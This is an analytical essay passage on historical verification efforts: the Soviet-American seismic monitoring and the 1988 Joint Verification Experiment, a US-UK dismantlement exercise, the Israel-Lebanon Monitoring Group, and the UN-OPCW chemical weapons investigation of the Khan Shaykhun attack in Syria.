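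Seismologists can reduce random errors by combining estimates from several kinds of waves. Three independent methods, each accurate to within a factor of 2, are together accurate to within a factor of about 1.5. Combining estimates doesn't reduce an error in the geological correction, because that error pushes every estimate in the same direction. Patience helped in the earlier noisy-monitoring example because false alarms came at random, but it is little use against a bad correction, which causes a false alarm at almost every large test.

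The remedy is to calibrate by measuring an explosion of known yield at the site. The treaty provided for an exchange of such data only after ratification, which several senators resisted because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately. Politics also delayed ratification, as Jimmy Carter preferred to pursue a complete ban and the Reagan administration opposed further limits on testing.

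### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

An official attempt to put an American seismic station inside the Soviet Union had already failed. The United States proposed one at Obninsk in 1979, and the Soviet Union accepted a few months later. By then Soviet troops were in Afghanistan, and the United States withdrew the offer because of its new controls on technology exports.

Private scientists succeeded seven years later, when NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed on 28 May 1986 to set up three stations around each country's main test site. A leading Soviet scientist told reporters that the project was meant to convince sceptics that a test ban could be verified (Los Angeles Times, 1986). The American side relied mainly on private foundations for funding, and NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put its first-year cost at $2.4 million.

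*A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) describes the team's work. Researchers from three American universities set up the first station at Karkaralinsk on 9 July, using portable instruments on the surface at first. Permanent stations followed, with boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep in granite. Soviet staff would live at the stations and run them continuously, while visiting Americans would work from the network's headquarters nearby.

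At first the scientists had no nuclear tests to record, because the Soviet Union had stopped testing in August 1985 and did not resume until February 1987. They studied earthquakes and background noise instead. Later the Soviets set off chemical explosions of known size near the test site. The instruments clearly picked up a ten-ton blast, less than a ten-thousandth of the treaty limit, from 255 km away.

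The Reagan administration was much less welcoming. It would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed American sites only if they also watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, its preferred device for measuring yields. The Soviet side said this was the wrong delegation for such a demonstration, and NRDC planned the Nevada stations without the Soviet seismologists. In 1987 the White House also rejected a proposal from members of Congress for twelve government-run stations in the Soviet Union, even though it criticised seismologists for lacking data from that country.

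In 1988 the US Geological Survey and a group of American universities began a joint programme with the Soviet Academy. They planned about 20 stations in the Soviet Union, and a comparable number in the United States sent data to the Soviet side.

### Two explosions, two methods

CORRTEX measures the size of an explosion by timing its shock wave. Workers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable and shortens it. Instruments on the surface record how fast the cable shortens, and a faster wave means a larger explosion. American officials said this hydrodynamic method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, and they wanted to use it for every test above 50 kilotons.

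The method depends on knowing the rock and the layout, although officials also called it direct. If engineers misjudge the distance between bomb and cable by one metre, the estimate for a test near 150 kilotons can be wrong by about 50 kilotons. For one American test of 62 kilotons, analysts got an average of 110 kilotons from a broad stretch of the recording and 60 from a better-chosen part.

Lamb, a physicist at the University of Illinois, noted that hydrodynamic methods are more intrusive than seismic ones. Visitors must bring equipment to the test site, whereas a seismometer can work from thousands of kilometres away. The White House nonetheless praised CORRTEX for its "nonintrusiveness" in a statement held by the Reagan Library (1988).

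Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to try the methods together at their December 1987 summit, and their foreign ministers signed the agreement for the Joint Verification Experiment in May 1988. Each country would explode one device of 100 to 150 kilotons and could measure the other's test by hydrodynamic and seismic methods. The Nevada test took place on 17 August and the one at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September.

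Several dozen Soviet scientists came to Nevada, where the Americans put CORRTEX cables in both the bomb's hole and a second one beside it. *Joint Verification Experiment*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, includes a photograph of specialists from both countries at Semipalatinsk with the test container before it went underground. Each government also gave the other the yields of five earlier tests. Neither government published the results, so the figures below come from newspaper reports and the Soviet news agency TASS.

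| Test | Measurement | Reported yield |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | American CORRTEX cables | 155 to 163 kt |
| Nevada | Soviet seismic stations | 140 kt |
| Semipalatinsk | American hydrodynamic equipment | 115 kt |
| Semipalatinsk | Soviet hydrodynamic equipment | 122 kt |

The Nevada result was awkward for Washington because CORRTEX, its preferred instrument, had apparently measured an American test above the treaty limit. TASS reported this gleefully. The chief American negotiator insisted that the yield was "clearly below" the limit, and he was probably right. If the true figure was 140 kilotons, the CORRTEX reading was at most 16% too high, well within the margin of error officials had claimed.

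### Why the argument changed

The Americans now had to defend a reading above the 150-kiloton limit as ordinary measurement error, which made it harder to treat similar readings from Soviet tests as evidence of cheating. Sykes later found that the average yield estimates for five Soviet tests between 1976 and mid-1988 were above the limit, the highest at 170 kilotons. He judged all the tests at the site in those years consistent with the treaty, though he could not rule out breaches of 10% or less.

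The two sides had also agreed on the instruments and the range of yields before the explosions, so neither could easily reject the figures as the other's propaganda. At Semipalatinsk, American and Soviet equipment produced results within about 6% of each other. The Americans had measured a Soviet test on site for the first time and could check their seismic formula against the result.

In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped calling Soviet violations "likely". It wrote instead that "past evidence suggested" that some tests had exceeded the limit, which allowed that the evidence might be wrong. After the experiment, negotiators had returned to Geneva and written a new verification protocol for the treaty. It let each side measure the other's larger tests on site and use seismic stations in the other's territory. The Senate unanimously approved the treaty on 25 September 1990. The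 Soviet Union held its last test a month later, before the treaty entered into force, so the Americans never used the new procedures on a Soviet explosion.

Van der Vink and Paine think the exercise diverted attention from a complete test ban. CORRTEX needs a hole drilled beside a known bomb, so it can't detect a secret test. Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that some officials regarded this weakness as a virtue because it slowed the move towards a ban. His account is strong evidence of some officials' motives, but it doesn't make the measurements less useful for settling whether the Soviet Union had kept to the 150-kiloton limit.

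Secrecy did more to limit their value. The United States refused to release the Soviet yields, so independent seismologists could not use them. A Soviet deputy foreign minister had reportedly said that his government was willing to release them. Sykes was able to check some other yields, which Soviet scientists had published in 1989. He fitted a formula without using them and, because they lay very close to it, concluded that they must be nearly correct.

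### From joint tests to joint laboratories

During the experiment, weapons scientists met counterparts they had spent their careers working against. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought meeting American nuclear physicists mattered more than the monitoring procedures. Mayhew (2021), in *Back to the Future*, traces decades of cooperation between the two countries' nuclear laboratories back to these visits. The laboratories worked together on treaty verification, nuclear safety and security, and basic science.

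This cooperation had almost disappeared by 2021. Some contact continued after the seizure of Crimea, at least for a while. In 2015 Russian, Kazakh and American seismologists, including staff from the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, published joint work on old Soviet seismograms (An, Ovtchinnikov et al., 2015). Such data were probably easier to share than data on current weapons. In 2016 Russia, under growing American sanctions, suspended a 2013 agreement on nuclear research.

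Mayhew proposed reviving the work through the laboratories and the two countries' academies of science. They could, for example, develop joint methods for analysing satellite images, or a shared record of treaty data that would reveal tampering. He admitted that this required a level of trust that no longer existed. He hoped the strategic stability talks begun in 2021 would create some, but Washington later broke them off.

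### A rehearsal between allies

Friendly governments have found joint verification difficult too. The United States and Britain have studied it together since 2000 under an agreement that lets them share nuclear secrets. In their first exercise, at a British weapons plant in 2002, small problems during the negotiations grew into "disagreement and mistrust" before the teams reached compromises, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration (2017), the American agency responsible for nuclear weapons.

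A much larger exercise ran from July 2010 to December 2011. The Americans played an invented country called Tachonia, and the British played another called Avalonia, according to Hauck and Russell's *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (2016). The players first negotiated which measuring devices and seals to use, then the detailed rules for using them. The monitors followed a simulated nuclear object through dismantlement and tried to confirm that nobody had swapped or diverted it.

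The trouble started over authentication, the process of checking that equipment is genuine and nobody has tampered with it. The monitors considered this their own business and did not expect to explain their decisions. The hosts wanted an equal part in it, because a mistake could make an honest country appear to be cheating. Hauck and Russell, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, report that the monitors found the hosts' questions "intrusive and controlling". When the monitors rebuffed them, the hosts began to doubt that the monitors sincerely wanted to cooperate.

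Both teams had sensible reasons, and neither country stood to lose any weapons. Real rivals would have much more reason to suspect each other, so they should settle who checks the equipment, and who may ask for explanations, before anyone arrives. One exercise can't show how often such quarrels would occur, but this one was realistic enough for the teams to discover a problem that the negotiated rules had not resolved. A group of 25 countries later ran its own dismantlement exercises in 2019 and 2022, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Exercises Build Foundation for Trust and Expertise*.

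### Had the leaders already decided?

A sceptic could say that the scientists cooperated only because their leaders had already decided to. Gorbachev had been offering to stop testing since 1985. In 1987 both governments sent their weapons scientists to Geneva to help the diplomats, and at that December's summit they ordered the joint experiment. A Soviet official later told Paine that Moscow wanted "not to offend" Washington while it pursued bigger arms agreements. The scientists' experience did not save their cooperation when relations collapsed after 2014.

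The objection mostly holds for access, since visiting a nuclear test site requires permission. It fits 1986 less well, because only the Soviet government supported the scientists' project that year. The American government obstructed the project, but joined similar work in 1988.

The leaders chose to hold the 1988 experiment, but they could not control its results or how strongly seismic waves travel under Kazakhstan. The Reagan administration joined the experiment to promote CORRTEX, then had to explain a reading that made its own test look illegal.

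Technical work can also outlast political support, though it may then have no use. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a plan for the agency to monitor surplus weapons material without revealing weapon designs. After the plan lapsed, American and Russian scientists kept developing the monitoring equipment, and they first demonstrated a prototype that satisfied both countries' security officials in 2010. Mayhew argues that scientists should start on such equipment early because political interest may end before the work is finished. Daley's proposal for joint tests of AI monitoring follows similar reasoning. In the test-ban dispute, the first joint measurement of an explosion came twelve years after the treaty took effect.

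## The Israel–Lebanon Monitoring Group, 1996–2000

For most of the 1990s, Israel and Hezbollah fought almost daily in southern Lebanon. From August 1996 until February 2000, officers and diplomats from Israel, Lebanon and Syria met in one room with American and French delegates to try to agree on which attacks had broken the rules. Unlike the nuclear commissions, which had dealt with weapons that nobody had used in combat, the group dealt with attacks whose victims had often died only days earlier, and it met while the fighting continued.

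Israel occupied a strip of Lebanon about nine miles deep, which it called a security zone. It controlled the zone together with the South Lebanon Army (SLA), a local militia it backed. Hezbollah, a Shia movement with Iranian and Syrian support, ambushed both forces there and sometimes fired Katyusha rockets into northern Israel. *The Israel-Lebanon Monitoring Group* (Frey 1997) describes how a spoken understanding from July 1993 broke down in April 1996. Israel then launched Operation Grapes of Wrath, seventeen days of air raids and shelling, during which Israeli shells killed about 100 civilians at a UN base in Qana. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Lebanon* puts the number of civilians killed in Lebanon at 154. The guerrillas fired 639 rockets into Israel but killed no civilians there.

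### Rules for a war that continued

The American and French foreign ministers shuttled between Jerusalem and Damascus, and on 26 April the United States announced a new understanding. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *Text Of Israel-Lebanon Cease-fire Understanding* (1996), Lebanon and Israel would ensure that:

- armed groups in Lebanon did not attack Israel with Katyushas or any other weapon;
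- Israel and "those cooperating with it", chiefly the SLA, did not fire at civilians or civilian targets in Lebanon;
- neither side made civilians the target of an attack, or launched attacks from populated areas or from industrial and electrical installations.

Under the 1996 understanding, soldiers and guerrillas could go on killing each other in the security zone. *The Practice and Case Law of Israel* (1998), a legal review, points out that this was not really a ceasefire, since it only regulated how the two sides fought. Nobody signed it, because Israel didn't want it to replace a peace treaty and Lebanon, which followed Syria's line, didn't want to seem to be making a separate deal.

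The US secretary of state, Warren Christopher, also wrote to the Israeli prime minister. In the letter, reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *First Lebanon War*, he accepted that Israel could respond in self-defence to any attack on its troops in Lebanon, including ambushes and roadside bombs. Frey adds that the letter extended the ban on launching attacks from villages to cover villages that armed groups used as bases. The Israelis therefore came to the meetings with more freedom to act than the published text gave them.

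The five governments took until 12 July to settle the working rules. The United States and France would take turns as chair, with an office in Cyprus, and the members would meet at Naqura in southern Lebanon, according to the Institute for Palestine Studies' *Friday, July 12, 1996*. Officers led the Israeli, Lebanese and Syrian delegations, while diplomats led the American and French ones.

Neither Hezbollah nor the SLA had a seat. Israel answered for the SLA and Lebanon for Hezbollah. The monitoring group's statements usually called Hezbollah "an armed Lebanese group". Syria dominated Lebanon's government and supported Hezbollah, so its presence probably mattered more than the Lebanese delegate's promises. That delegate had to defend a militia his government did not control, and his arguments were sometimes strained. After two Katyushas landed in Israel in July 1997, he claimed that the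 understanding had never classed Katyushas as ordnance, although its first rule mentions them by name.

### One complaint from start to finish

In October 1996 Israeli shells injured thirteen people in the Lebanese village of Safad al-Baltikh. Under the group's working rules, a government had 24 hours to complain to the chairman, who sent copies to the other members and had to call a meeting within three days. The delegates met from 14 to 18 October. *The Practice and Case Law of Israel* describes such long meetings as a normal result of the rules.

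Lebanon maintained that Hezbollah had not attacked from the village. The Israeli delegate regretted the injuries but said his army had responded proportionately to a Hezbollah attack. The Lebanese and Syrian delegates thought Israel had shelled the village on purpose, to raise tension before a larger operation.

The members could decide whether a complaint needed a field check, and this time a military representative of the group went on a fact-finding mission. Based on his findings, all five members agreed that Israeli artillery had caused the injuries and damage. They could not agree on why the Israelis had fired or establish whether the gunners meant to hit civilians, so they recorded the disagreement and did not find that Israel had broken the understanding.

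Under the working rules, a report named the party responsible for a violation only if the members were unanimous. Otherwise, they recorded what each delegate had said. In January 1998, for example, the Israeli delegate said that a shell from an armed group had scattered shrapnel on the settlement of Zar'it. The Lebanese delegate said that he had no confirmation of any shelling and that there was too little information to justify a complaint. The group urged everyone to take greater precautions.

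Over time the members developed a scale of wording:

| Wording | Example |
|---|---|
| Each side's version, with no finding | Shrapnel at Zar'it, January 1998 |
| Cause agreed, but no violation found | Safad al-Baltikh, October 1996 |
| Harm "deplored" | A woman hurt by shelling at Louaize, November 1996 |
| Unintentional violation | A Katyusha that injured a Lebanese civilian, July 1997 |
| Violation condemned | SLA shelling of Joun and Kfar Melki, August 1997 |
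| "Grave violation" condemned | SLA shelling of Sidon, August 1997 |

Some complaints never got onto this scale. After attackers killed two Israeli soldiers on leave in April 1997, Israel argued that soldiers on leave were civilians and Lebanon disagreed. The members could agree only that discussing such things was useful. In *Arnoun 'Not a Civilian Matter'*, Blanford (1999) expected the group to refuse the case of Arnoun, a village Israel annexed in February 1999, because it concerned sovereignty rather than danger to civilians. Observers told him that the United States had wanted the group to take the case so that the US would not have to veto a UN Security Council meeting.

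### How often the group assigned blame

Waldman's *Arbitrating Armed Conflict* (2003) contains the group's public statements and a study of what the group had come to mean by "civilian" and "populated area". Michael Reisman, a Yale law professor who recommended the book, counts 103 meetings and 607 complaints, and describes all the complaints as resolved. That is generous, because many of the statements merely put the two sides' versions next to each other.

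Frey summarises 21 statements by the group on complaints from September 1996 to September 1997. The statements cover at least 68 complaints, but only six of the statements found a violation or condemned anyone. Those six contain eleven clear findings about particular attacks, five against Israel or the SLA and six against Lebanese armed groups. Including borderline cases, the group assigned blame in roughly one complaint in five. The true share may be a little higher, because some decisions did not appear in the public statements. In December 1996 JTA, a Jewish news agency, reported that the group had blamed Beirut for a rocket attack, but Frey lists no statement from that month's meeting.

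On 20 February 1997, the monitoring group condemned Israeli shelling that had killed a Lebanese woman, which it could not have done without Israel's consent. Lebanon had already let the group describe a rocket attack on Israel as a violation. Hassan Nasrallah, Hezbollah's leader, had predicted in January that "neither Israel nor Lebanon will denounce themselves" and that the group would therefore never denounce anyone.

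The group could not punish anyone, so a government that agreed to its own condemnation risked only embarrassment. The delegates may also have traded admissions. All three statements that assigned blame in July and August 1997 blamed both sides, but this is weak evidence of a bargain because both sides were shooting at civilians by then.

Delegates also found it easier to admit a violation when they could call it unintentional. In July 1997 the Israeli delegate apologised for tank fire that had killed a farmer, and explained that the soldiers had mistaken him for a guerrilla. The group found a violation regardless of the soldiers' intentions. In another case, the Slovak newspaper SME reported that the Israeli delegate called the shelling of two villages "unintentional" and promised extra precautions, while the Lebanese delegate promised precautions against mortar fire near houses.

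### August 1997 to February 2000

The group faced its first severe test in August 1997. It considered eleven complaints on 10–12 August and condemned an SLA bombardment and a rocket attack on the Israeli town of Kiryat Shmona. Worse attacks followed within days, when the SLA shelled the city of Sidon, killing six civilians and wounding 42, and Hezbollah fired dozens of rockets at populated areas. The delegates met again on 20–23 August, condemned both attacks, and declared that retaliating against civilians was incompatible with the understanding. They told Israel to restrain the SLA and Lebanon to restrain its armed groups.

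In another round of violence, Israel killed seven Lebanese civilians, and Hezbollah replied with rockets that wounded about 16 Israelis. Israel apologised, and the monitoring group blamed both sides, according to JTA. In June 1999 Israeli aircraft bombed bridges and power stations and Hezbollah rockets killed two civilians in Kiryat Shmona, but the monitoring group again kept meeting.

The monitoring group broke down in February 2000. Hezbollah had killed several Israeli soldiers in a few weeks, and Israel bombed three Lebanese power stations in response. The delegates met at Naqura on 11 February, but the Israelis walked out after Hezbollah killed another soldier. The meetings did not resume, and in May Israel withdrew its troops from southern Lebanon.

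A gap in the understanding helps to explain this ending. It allowed Hezbollah to attack soldiers, so the deaths that caused the most anger in Israel were violations only if the guerrillas had fired from a village, as Israel often claimed. Even a perfectly fair group could not have condemned a lawful ambush. Israel's reprisal was harder to defend under the rules, since in August 1997 the group had treated the destruction of a single electricity pylon as an attack on a civilian target.

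### Did fewer civilians die?

Frey concluded that the group had reduced violence against civilians, and his figures support this for Israelis. Hezbollah fired Katyushas into northern Israel on 24 days in the first four months of 1996, 16 of them during Operation Grapes of Wrath. The other eight were in the roughly one hundred days before the operation, or about one day in 13. In the sixteen months after it, Hezbollah fired Katyushas into northern Israel on nine days, or about one day in 55.

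By his figures, however, Lebanese civilian casualties rose. Excluding Grapes of Wrath, 31 civilians were killed or injured in 1996 and 123 in the first eight months of 1997. August 1997 accounts for more than 60 of the 123, but even from January to July the monthly rate was about three times that of 1996. The 1996 figure may be too low, since thirteen people were hurt in Safad al-Baltikh alone. Still, the figures give no evidence that everyday fighting became safer for Lebanese civilians.

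The better argument for the group is that it helped prevent another operation like Grapes of Wrath, which would have killed far more people than the skirmishes did. Brigadier General David Tzur, the Israeli representative, said that several incidents would have escalated if they had happened before April 1996. Nasrallah said Hezbollah would not "jump the gun" while the understanding had a chance of working. Delegates told Waldman in 2000 that after especially bad attacks the group had arranged immediate private contacts that prevented reprisals. *Lebanon's Force for Good*, Waldman's 2006 newspaper article, quotes an Israeli general who recalled his counterparts saying goodbye to him in tears.

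These witnesses and the governments that backed the arrangement all had reasons to praise it. A British minister told the House of Lords that the group had reduced tension "on numerous occasions", but declined to list its findings because doing so would cost too much (UK Parliament, 1999). Praise from both Nasrallah and Israeli generals is stronger evidence, because they agreed on very little else.

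The unwritten 1993 understanding, which had no monitoring group, lasted about 32 months before a major Israeli operation, while the written 1996 understanding lasted about 45 months before its monitoring group collapsed. Two cases prove little, and the written rules might have worked as well without the group's meetings. The group probably helped delay a larger war, but nobody can say how many lives it saved.

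In *Unlawful Killings During Operation Grapes of Wrath* (1996), Amnesty International feared that politics would hamper the group and proposed using the International Fact-Finding Commission, a body of independent experts. The experts could have written blunter reports, since they would not have needed Israel and Lebanon to agree on every sentence. But they could not have arranged private contact between enemy officers. The Lebanese and Syrian delegates officially addressed only the chairman, yet the Israeli press reported in 1997 that Tzur had been in contact with his Syrian counterpart for almost a year, although their governments were not officially talking at the time.

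### The meetings after 2006 and the committee of 2024

After Israel and Hezbollah fought a full-scale war in 2006, the commander of the UN force in southern Lebanon began chairing regular meetings of Israeli and Lebanese officers, again at Naqura and without Hezbollah. Much of their work concerned the Blue Line, which the UN had drawn in 2000 to confirm Israel's withdrawal.

In August 2010 Lebanese soldiers opened fire on Israelis who were cutting down trees near the line. The Century Foundation, an American think tank, recounts that one Israeli, two Lebanese soldiers and a journalist died, although both sides said they wanted to avoid another conflict. Lebanon claimed the trees were on its side. The UN force found they were on the Israeli side, and brought officers from the two armies together soon afterwards. Surveyors could locate the trees, so the question was easier to answer than those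 the old group often faced about a gunner's intentions. The meetings lapsed after Israel and Hezbollah began exchanging fire in October 2023.

The arrangement that stopped that war in November 2024 demanded much more than the one of 1996. Under the terms set out in *The United States and France Facilitate Cessation of Hostilities* (2025), Lebanon had to prevent Hezbollah and other armed groups from carrying out any operations against Israel, and Israel had to stop all offensive operations against Lebanese targets. The Lieber Institute's *The Suspension of Hostilities in the Israel-Hezbollah Armed Conflict* reports that the two governments also recommitted themselves to Security Council Resolution 1701, which had called in 2006 for Israeli forces to leave and the Lebanese army to deploy in the south. An American general chaired the monitoring committee, which also included members from France,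 Israel, Lebanon and the UN force.

The committee did not prevent a return to war about fifteen months later, on 2 March 2026. By 16 April the fighting had killed more than 2,294 people in Lebanon, according to health ministry figures cited by the International Bar Association's Human Rights Institute (IBAHRI, 2026). The United States brokered a second ceasefire, which began on 17 April. It was due to last ten days and had no formal text, according to *The road to the second Lebanon ceasefire* (FDD's Long War Journal, 2026).

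On 26 June Israel, Lebanon and the United States signed a framework agreement. Just Security's *The Israel-Lebanon Framework Agreement* describes it as a plan to end the state of war, under which the Lebanese army would take sole control of Lebanon's territory and Israeli forces would withdraw. In late 2026 it was unclear what role, if any, the 2024 committee still had in examining incidents.

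## The UN–OPCW investigation in Syria, 2015–2017

In August 2015 the United States and Russia, which backed opposite sides in Syria's civil war, created the Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM), which could name whoever had carried out a chemical attack. Unlike the Israel–Lebanon group, it could blame a government without that government's agreement. The JIM blamed the Syrian government four times before closing in November 2017, after Russia vetoed its renewal.

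Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed many people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which left the country in 2014. Reports of new attacks with chlorine soon followed. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the convention, sent a Fact-Finding Mission, which concluded with a high degree of confidence that chlorine had been used as a weapon in three villages between April and August 2014.

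Thirty-two witnesses had seen or heard helicopters just before those attacks. France's delegate to the Security Council said that only one party to the war had that capacity. But the mission had no authority to say who was responsible.

### Why Moscow and Washington agreed

The five permanent members of the Security Council negotiated over the new body for months, then left the United States and Russia to settle the last disagreements. All fifteen members voted for it on 7 August. The record of the UN Security Council's *7501st meeting* (2015) shows that the two countries explained their votes very differently. Samantha Power, the American ambassador, said that "pointing the finger matters" and hoped that a court would one day use the evidence. Vitaly Churkin, her Russian counterpart, complained that politicians had been making propaganda out of the unanswered question of who was responsible.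 He also called the removal of Syria's chemical arsenal one of the Council's greatest successes, which new attacks threatened to spoil.

Russia probably agreed to the inquiry mainly because agreeing carried little risk. Security Council Report's *Syria* (2015), written just before the vote, noted that no Council member expected the findings to lead to sanctions, since members assumed that Russia would veto any. Russia may also have hoped that the inquiry would clear its ally Syria, which denied ever using chemical weapons and blamed jihadist groups.

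The terms also limited Russia's risk. The JIM could examine only incidents in which the Fact-Finding Mission had found that chemical weapons were used or probably used. As IDSA's *Investigating the use of Chemical Weapons in Syria* points out, this excluded the Ghouta attack, which a separate UN investigation had confirmed. The mandate in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2235* (2015) lasted only a year unless the Council voted to extend it.

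### Two bodies with different questions

The Fact-Finding Mission investigated whether anyone had used a chemical as a weapon, and the JIM then investigated who had done so. The JIM was set up to name culprits, whereas the Dogger Bank admirals had held a commander responsible without formally blaming him.

The United States and Russia shared the mandate but did not carry out the investigation themselves. Unlike in the naval reviews and the nuclear commissions, no American or Russian officer represented his country. A three-member panel, headed in 2017 by Edmond Mulet, a UN assistant secretary-general, led the JIM and its professional staff, who came from many countries. The investigators worked in The Hague, and the JIM also had a political office in New York and a liaison officer in Damascus. This arrangement kept either power from blocking a finding from inside the investigation, but it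 also left both without an expert of their own who had taken part and might have vouched for the result at home.

The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Seventh report* (2017) describes its methods. The investigators listed every plausible scenario, including those that governments had proposed, and collected evidence for and against each. They interviewed witnesses, bought satellite images, and had outside institutes check more than 250 photographs and videos for signs of manipulation. When a government offered information, they looked for at least one independent source to confirm it. They also watched for circular reporting, in which several sources repeat the same original claim.

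Resolution 2235 required Syria to give the JIM full access to places, people and materials, but in practice the investigators could not force anyone to hand over documents and had no means of protecting witnesses.

The JIM's panel also had to decide how much evidence was enough. In its fourth report (United Nations, 2016), the panel explained that it was not a court and had set its own standard. It required "sufficient" credible and reliable evidence to determine that a party was involved. A criminal court would normally require more to convict someone, but the JIM had no power to imprison anyone.

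### The attack on Khan Shaykhun

Early on 4 April 2017, sarin spread through Khan Shaykhun, a rebel-held town in north-western Syria. The Fact-Finding Mission identified about 100 dead and at least 200 survivors with acute poisoning. On 7 April the United States fired cruise missiles at Sha'irat airbase, which it said the attacking aircraft had used. It had therefore acted on its own conclusion about who was responsible before the JIM began work on the case that summer.

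The JIM started with eight scenarios and investigated three in depth. One was that an aircraft had dropped a chemical bomb. Another, which Syria maintained, was that someone had exploded a container of sarin on the road to frame the government. The third was that an air strike had hit a rebel store of chemicals, but the investigators found no sign that sarin had come from either of the suspected buildings.

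The finding then depended on what had made a crater in a road in the north of the town, about 1.5 metres wide and half a metre deep. Syria argued that it came from an explosive charge of up to 10 kg placed beside a 25-litre container of sarin. Three institutes and two individual experts studied the pictures for the JIM. A metal cabinet three to five metres from the crater had no significant holes in it, which would be odd if 10 kg of explosive had gone off nearby. A large piece of metal was also buried too deep for an explosion on the surface to have driven it there. The experts thought a heavy object had struck the road at high speed, most likely a liquid-filled bomb with only a small explosive charge.

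The chemistry was more ingenious. Syria made its sarin by mixing an alcohol with a precursor called DF, and the OPCW had kept samples of Syrian DF when it removed the stockpile in 2014. A laboratory compared their impurities with those in samples from Khan Shaykhun:

- All five samples of the stockpile contained an impurity known as PF6. It forms when the manufacturer uses hydrogen fluoride, a dangerous gas that is hard to handle outside a chemical plant, and distilling the DF does not remove it.
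- Two of the five also contained phosphorus oxychloride. When chemists made sarin from such DF, two further types of impurity appeared.
- The samples from Khan Shaykhun contained PF6 and both of those further types.

The JIM concluded that the DF had very probably come from Syria's own stockpile. It added that this did not show who had released the sarin, since someone could in theory have stolen the ingredients.

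The evidence about aircraft was weaker. Syrian logbooks recorded two missions at the time of the attack, but against other places. One pilot said he had come no closer to the town than seven to nine kilometres, while a map from another source put an aircraft about five kilometres away. A weapons expert thought a bomb could reach the town from those distances, depending on the aircraft's height, speed and path. The investigators found no specific information that confirmed or ruled out an attack by a plane from Sha'irat. Syria also gave conflicting accounts. In April its government had announced that it bombed the town with conventional weapons at around midday, but an air force representative later told the JIM that no Syrian aircraft had attacked the town that day.

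| Evidence | What it suggested | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures of the crater | A bomb dropped from the air | Someone had disturbed the site |
| Filler cap and metal fragments | A Syrian chemical bomb | Unidentified people had removed them, and nobody had recorded who held them |
| Impurities in the sarin | DF from Syria's stockpile | Did not show who released it |
| Logbooks, maps and a pilot's account | Syrian aircraft within range | No record of a strike on the town |
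| Medical records | Large-scale sarin poisoning | 57 patients apparently admitted before the attack |

There was no record of who had held the fragments (a chain of custody), so someone could have planted or swapped them. The JIM accepted that this reduced their value as proof.

The hospital records are harder to excuse, because they show ten patients in a hospital 125 km away at seven o'clock, at most half an hour after the attack. The JIM suggested that the cause was either poor record-keeping in the chaos or a staged attack, and admitted that it had not investigated which. It should have, because a hostile reader would look for this sort of anomaly first.

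One of the JIM's minor arguments was also weak. The JIM took the sarin still present at the crater ten days later as a sign of a large bomb. By its own figures, a bomb would carry 150 to 250 litres and leave 10–15% of that on the ground, or 15 to 37.5 litres. A 25-litre container that left more than 60% of its contents on the road would also have left over 15 litres.

Even so, staging the attack would have required both sarin made from the government's own precursor and a fake bomb crater good enough to mislead several independent specialists. No witness reported seeing anyone place a device there. On 26 October 2017 the UN sent the Security Council the panel's conclusion that it was "confident" the Syrian government was responsible.

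### Russia's objections

Russian officials held a press conference in Moscow on 2 November to dispute the report. They complained that the investigators had never visited Khan Shaykhun and had taken no samples when they went to Sha'irat airbase.

The JIM had explained both decisions. Khan Shaykhun was in a war zone under the control of the Nusrah Front, which the UN lists as a terrorist organisation. Somebody had since filled the crater with concrete, and a visit might have endangered witnesses. At Sha'irat, a single chemical bomb was unlikely to have left detectable traces on a base of about ten square kilometres.

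The defence for not visiting Khan Shaykhun is convincing, partly because the JIM did not visit the site in another case in the same report. That case, which the Syrian government itself had reported, concerned mustard gas attacks on the village of Umm Hawsh in September 2016. The JIM relied on witnesses, pictures and expert analysis, with some help from a Russian military team's findings, and blamed Islamic State. Anyone who rejects the Khan Shaykhun finding because nobody went there should doubt the Umm Hawsh finding too.

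The decision not to take samples is harder to defend. Suppose, to invent a figure, that samples from a base involved in the attack had a 5% chance of showing traces six months later. A clean result would then be 95% as likely at that base as at an uninvolved one, so it would prove almost nothing, though Syria would certainly have advertised it. But a positive result would have badly damaged Syria's account. The team was already at the base with three OPCW experts, and taking samples would have removed Russia's simplest complaint.

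### Five votes and the end of the mandate

On 24 October, two days before the report came out, the United States asked the Council to extend the JIM for a year. Russia wanted to discuss the findings first, according to Gulf Times' *Russia vetoes inquiry over Syria gas attacks*. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, proposed adjourning until 7 November and said the early vote was meant to dishonour his country. The United Nations summary of the meeting also records his assurance that the day's decision would not affect the JIM's future.

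| Date in 2017 | Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October | Russia: adjourn until 7 November | Defeated, with 4 in favour and 8 against |
| 24 October | United States: extend for a year | 11 in favour, 2 against; Russian veto |
| 16 November | United States: extend for a year | 11 in favour, 2 against; Russian veto |
| 16 November | Bolivia: a rival one-year extension | Rejected |
| 17 November | Japan: extend for 30 days | 12 in favour, 2 against; Russian veto |

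The mandate expired at midnight on 17 November with other cases still pending, including a sarin attack near al-Lataminah five days before the one on Khan Shaykhun. Human Rights Watch had cited the al-Lataminah attack in October as a reason to renew the inquiry.

Russia's request for a delay was reasonable, since the report was due within days and the old mandate had more than three weeks left. The Americans gained little by forcing the vote. Russia's last veto is much harder to explain as a wish for a better investigation. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe* describes Russia as demanding substantial reform. Japan's draft offered to discuss reform by asking the Secretary-General to propose changes to the JIM's structure and methods within 20 days (United Nations, 2017).

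### What ended the mechanism?

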